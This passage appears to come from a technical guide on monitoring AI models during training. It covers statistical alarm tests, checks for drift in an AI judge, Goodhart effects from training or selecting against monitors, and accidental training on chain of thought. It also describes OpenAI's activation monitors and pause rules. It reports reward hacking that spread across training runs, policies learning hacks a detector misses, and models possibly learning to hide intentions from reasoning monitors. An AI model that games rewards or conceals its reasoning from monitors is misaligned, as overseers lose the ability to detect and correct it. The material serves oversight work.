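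A long period of good behaviour makes this test slow to detect a later change. After 1,000 responses at a rate of 1%, the product is typically around 0.0001. If the rate then rises to 3%, the test needs over 900 more responses to raise the alarm. The team can avoid this delay by starting an additional product at every checkpoint and raising the alarm when the one started at checkpoint $k$ reaches $20k(k+1)$. The chance of any false alarm stays below 5% because the terms $1/(k(k+1))$ add up to 1. The product started at the tenth checkpoint has to reach 2,200, which takes roughly 600 responses at a rate of 3%.

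Even a valid test can give the wrong answer if an AI judge grades the responses and the judge changes. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of human-labeled responses and regularly has the current judge regrade them. The model under training can't affect these grades, so a change in them must come from the judge. When Li switched to a newer version of the judge, this method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs.

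### Tuning against the monitor

A monitor becomes less informative once a team uses it to steer training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that training metrics often serve as signals for early stopping or as part of the loss, which makes them highly susceptible to Goodhart's law. For example, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when researchers penalized the reward hacks their detector could find, the policies ended up with a high rate of hacks that it missed.

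Selecting checkpoints has a similar effect, even if the monitor is never part of the loss. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true harm rate of 5%, and the team tests each on 200 new responses. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 2.5%, so the team would release a checkpoint that appears twice as safe as the average but is no safer. Testing the selected checkpoint again on new prompts would correct the estimate.

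A team that adjusts the settings after each alarm until the alarm stops may also find settings that avoid detection instead of fixing the problem. To guard against this, it can reserve one test that plays no part in training, early stopping or the choice of settings, and record every use of that test.

Teams can also train against a monitor by accident. Many developers read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of bad behaviour. Rewarding or penalizing that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The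 reward function either receives the chain of thought or it doesn't, so a program could check its inputs at every training step.

### What developers report doing

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) contains some of the most specific published rules for monitoring during training. It describes detectors that read a model's internal activations at every generated token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to generate the responses it covers.

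OpenAI also decided in advance how to respond to an alarm. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

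These rules mainly concern dangerous actions, such as data theft or unauthorized access, rather than the conditions in the table. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but the announcement gives no numerical limits for that evidence. OpenAI also doesn't say there how often it refits its activation detectors, which it uses on models that are still changing.

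Monitoring of this kind has already found reward hacking in a large run. OpenAI used a language model to read another model's chain of thought and actions during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The share of flagged responses rose sharply twice, each time because a reward hack had spread to nearly all of the training environments.
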